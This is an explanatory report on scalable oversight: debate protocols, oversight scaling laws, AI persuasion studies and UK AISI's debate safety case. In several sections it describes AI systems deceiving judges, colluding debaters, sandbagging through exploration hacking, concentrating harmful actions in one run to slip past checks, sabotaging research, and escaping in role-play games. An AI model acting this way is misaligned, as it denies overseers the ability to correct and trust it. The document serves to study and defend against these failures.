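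## Do the protocols hold up as models outgrow their judges?

Every experiment so far has tested a protocol with particular models, and developers keep releasing stronger ones. People's ability to follow an argument improves much more slowly, so an official who can judge a debate between today's AIs about the lead pipes might be unable to follow one between next year's. Nobody can yet test human judges with AIs that far surpass people in every field. Researchers instead study how oversight changes as models improve, measure how well AIs already persuade people, and work out the conditions a protocol would need to keep working.

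### Measuring the gap between overseer and overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. AI models played both sides in four games, so the results are only indirect evidence about people. In the debate game, two Houdinis defended opposite answers over three rounds, and the Guard acted as judge.

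Each model received one Elo rating as Guard and another as Houdini. The ratings use the same formula as Khan and colleagues' tournament, so a Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini should win about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They then fitted a line to show how much a model's rating in each role rose with its general ability. The line can be flat at both ends, because some models are too weak to play at all and others already play perfectly. In a simple counting game, for example, ratings stopped rising once models had found the winning strategy.

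In debate, judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of four sets of questions, while debaters' ratings stayed level, possibly because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. On the fourth set, ability made little difference in either role.

### A chain of overseers

If a person can't oversee a very strong AI directly, they could start with one that is only slightly stronger than they are. Once they trust that AI, it could oversee a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

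*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more opportunities to fail. The table compares two invented games in which the final AI is 800 points stronger than the first overseer. In the first game, an overseer and an AI of equal ability would each win half the time. In the second, the overseer has an easier task, which is equivalent to giving it 600 extra points.

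| Steps | Gap at each step | Success in the even game | Success in the game that favours the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.0% | 24% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.8% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 0.3% | 68% |
| 8 | 100 | 0.03% | 65% |

Nested oversight helps a lot in the second game but does harm in the first, so a developer would need to know how much a protocol favours the overseer before relying on it.

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to project the success of nested oversight when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. They chose the best number of steps for each game.

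| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who has the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The projection suggests that an AI judge would learn almost nothing from a debate at this gap, because debate's success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Debate still has the highest rate of the four games, but a player who acted at random would almost never win the other three. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, with debate approaching 50%.

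Even a much better success rate might not be enough if developers have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If a failure is permanent and has probability *p* each time, the chance of having lost control reaches one half after this many generations:

log(1/2) / log(1 − *p*)

For a 10% chance of failure, the answer is about 6.6.

### What the curves can say about people

The curves are most useful for comparing protocols. Engels and colleagues recommend games in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than the AI it oversees. Debate meets the second condition, because judges improved with extra ability and debaters didn't. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini gained more than the Guard, mainly because stronger models wrote working programs more often. They were no better at getting a working program past the Guard.

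However, the curves can't show how well a person would do. People have no Chatbot Arena rating, so researchers would have to give them the same debates to find out where they fall on the curves. More capable judges do better, but that is little help to someone whose ability is fixed. Khan and colleagues found that ratings given by AI judges were a rough guide to what persuades people, so a person's results might not follow the curves at all.

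The projections also extend straight lines past the models tested and assume that neither side's skill levels off. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of the chain and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In a real chain, the first overseer might miss a flaw that the next AI then passes on. The Houdinis were also instructed to deceive, and an AI that learned deception in training might behave differently.

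### AI persuaders against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports how people respond to a persuader when no opponent argues the other side. It covers four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

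To help the human debaters persuade as well as they could, the researchers let them choose the policies they expected to argue best, paid them for about eight hours of research and had them compete for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
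| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then practised with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their improvement could have been due to chance. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

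The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

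The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but that wouldn't help a judge who gives a verdict straight away.

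These people weren't oversight judges, because they discussed policies, which have no agreed right answer, and earned nothing for being correct. Hackenburg and colleagues also never had two AIs argue against each other, so the results show how convincing a single AI can be. They are most relevant to consultancy and to an official who asks an ordinary chatbot about the pipes.

### Would two strong persuaders cancel out?

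The hopeful view of debate is that both sides would have the same speed, knowledge and skill. If one AI makes 37 claims, an equally fast opponent can check them all and point out the false ones. The flat line for debaters in Engels and colleagues' experiments fits this view, as does Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts.

Irving gave Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast a political analogy for this in June 2026. He said that Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader of the US Senate, watched members come and go and called votes when enough of his opponents had left the room. Nobody equally skilled was working against him. Irving thinks a second Johnson on the other side could have explained the trick to everyone, and the Senate could have changed the rule.

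But the analogy works because anyone can understand the trick once they hear about it. In a technical dispute, the judge may be unable to follow either side, and two AIs making 37 claims each would give the judge 74 to assess. If the two AIs' persuasion cancelled out perfectly, the judge would be back to guessing, so debate needs the true answer to keep some advantage after both sides have done their best.

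Whether debate holds up may depend on why extra claims persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. They suggest three explanations, which have different implications for debate. If people treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, equal numbers should cancel out and the judge can compare the content. If every claim adds a little persuasion whether or not it's true, the honest side can only win by getting the judge to discount false ones. In the worst case, extra claims persuade because they raise the chance that one will suit the listener's prejudices. Both debaters would then find such a claim, but the dishonest one would have more to choose from because it can make things up.

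Limits on length offer some protection. The constrained AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the word limits in the Google DeepMind team's training runs stopped the critic from winning by writing more, though they also made its explanations somewhat worse. Recursive debate offers more protection, because the judge never sees most of the argument.

### When the output is a whole project

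Many AI agents now deliver whole programs, analyses or reports. Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, which people can't grade well if they don't understand the science or its implications. If the official asked an agent to plan the replacement of every lead pipe in town, two AIs would have no single answer to dispute.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes how developers might apply debate to such work. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for about 12 hours on a task that would take people one to two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. Debate enters at two points:

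1. While the agent works, two AIs debate each of its actions, with questions such as whether this is the right next step. The developer regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts.
2. When the agent has finished, a version of the model trained as a checker debates whether the paper contains untrue claims. The company repeats this debate several times and uses the paper only if it passes every time.

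Repeating a debate can filter out many more false papers if judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose a false paper has a 20% chance of surviving one debate and a sound paper has a 95% chance. Only 0.03% of false papers would survive five debates, compared with 77% of sound ones. But if a false paper survives by exploiting a mistake that judges share, later debates are no more likely to catch it than the first.

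A question about untrue claims can also miss a misleading omission. Every figure in the official's pipe plan might be correct even though the plan leaves out the cheapest option. UK AISI acknowledges that true but misleading statements could pass the final check, and hopes that debates about individual actions would catch some of them. Errors that are harmless individually but harmful together would still be hard to notice. It's also unclear what should count as one action, or whether a researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running can be defended step by step.

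*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test with AI judges in which debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged research.

### A safety case as a chain of assumptions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI sketched one to find out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate. Its four main claims are that the AI has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means being mostly honest, that the AI stays honest in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The first two claims depend on several assumptions.

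| What has to be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models of a practical size can play the game well | Partial. Theorems limit the size that debaters need, but the limit can be enormous |
| Training leads to that way of playing | Weak. Fast methods exist for much simpler games, and the first attempt to train with prover-estimator debate failed |
| The debaters don't hold back during training | None. Researchers have only early ideas for checking this |
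| A debate along one path gives the same verdict as a review of every argument | Theorems, but only for arguments that small errors can't overturn. Nobody knows how many research questions qualify |
| Human verdicts on the final claims are reliable enough | Mixed. Experiments have found both useful verdicts and systematic biases |
| Continued training keeps the AI honest in use | Reasoning only |
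| A few errors can't do serious harm | Reasoning about an imagined workplace |

The argument needs all of these assumptions to hold, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for a lack of evidence for another. UK AISI concludes that the argument isn't strong with current techniques, and expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts. People would also be too slow to judge every debate, so the sketch has a model imitate their verdicts, which adds the assumption that the imitation is accurate.

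Obfuscated arguments could make the fourth assumption in the table false. Irving, one of the sketch's four authors, has said he hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and for sets of questions designed to provoke such arguments.

The last assumption also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, one in 1,000 is harmful, and ruining a project takes ten harmful actions in the same run. If the errors are random, that will happen about once in nine million runs. But an AI that chose when to cause harm could take no harmful actions in nine runs and all ten in the next, with the same average error rate. UK AISI treats the remaining errors as if a hostile AI had chosen them, so a developer would have to show that the agent can't concentrate them in one run. The sketch's main safeguard is to reset the data centre after each run, which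 makes it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs.

This reasoning applies only to work in which an AI would have to take many harmful actions to do serious damage. If a single action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards would be too late. UK AISI suggests debating proposed actions before the AI takes them, but it is "far from confident" that this and its other ideas would work.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on safety cases for AI alignment, including this line of work, for mostly trying to justify a system after its development. In industries such as those where safety cases originated, engineers use them throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. Before training the debaters, a developer who followed that practice would start asking how a debate might fail.

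### Debaters that cooperate or hold back

Debate relies on each AI trying to beat the other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead work together to deceive the judge, a possibility they left out of their experiments. The opposed rewards in a single debate discourage this, but two copies of one model might share a goal beyond the score, such as hiding a certain weakness from people.

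Suppose Alice gives a false answer about the pipes and Bob knows a decisive objection. If he raises it even once in a thousand debates, he wins that debate and training makes him more likely to raise it again. But training can't reinforce the objection if he never raises it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy and so prevents training from reinforcing it. The debates might look normal to the developer, with rewards levelling off as if both AIs were debating as well as they could.

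UK AISI proposes several ways to look for this. A developer could have a trusted model write many versions of an argument, to see whether any is much better than those the debater produces. It could also keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob to defeat her. If her reward hardly falls, that's some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But the same could happen if Bob is also holding back, so the developer needs a separate reason to trust that his training works. Finally, the developer could study the model's internal workings for signs that it is passing up rewards.

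The model that imitates human judges poses a similar risk because it might misreport what people would say, perhaps in cooperation with the debaters. UK AISI suggests testing whether that model is capable of such deception. The test would stop being reassuring once judge models became capable enough to appear honest while deceiving.

UK AISI still considers this problem easier than looking for hidden intentions, which are hard to define. A developer only has to show that the debaters aren't giving up much reward. But that is valuable only if the reward is sound, because a debater that explores every strategy will also find the judge's predictable mistakes.

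### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most prominent writers to warn about superhuman AI. gustaf (2026) published the exchange as *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*. Each began by naming beliefs the other might reject. Yudkowsky said he expected the alignment of superhuman AI to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

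Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so better theorems alone can't answer it. A company could have a sound protocol and still skip the resets, shorten the debates or let a persuasive AI talk its staff into exceptions. UK AISI's sketch has the same weak point, since it depends on evidence that the developer will follow the deployment rules. The sketch suggests regular checks by outsiders.

Irving disagrees even though he isn't confident in the AI companies' present plans. Two months earlier, he told Reed that these plans combine some form of scalable oversight with close monitoring and training for good character. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. He expects a "phase shift" when models surpass people, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point.

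He gave an example from his time at DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later trained it to write poetry too, its factual answers remained free of racist remarks, but it readily wrote racist poems. The team could see and correct this failure, but people might not recognise a similar one in a model that surpassed its judges, and the damage might be irreversible.

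Irving wants to fill this gap in the evidence with mathematics and scaled-down experiments that reproduce the difficulty of judging a stronger AI. He is now chief scientist at Resolution, a non-profit that does this work. A proof that a method fails would also be useful, because it could justify abandoning the method or slowing down. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might take ten to twenty. He wants governments to slow AI development now to give researchers time to find out which methods work.
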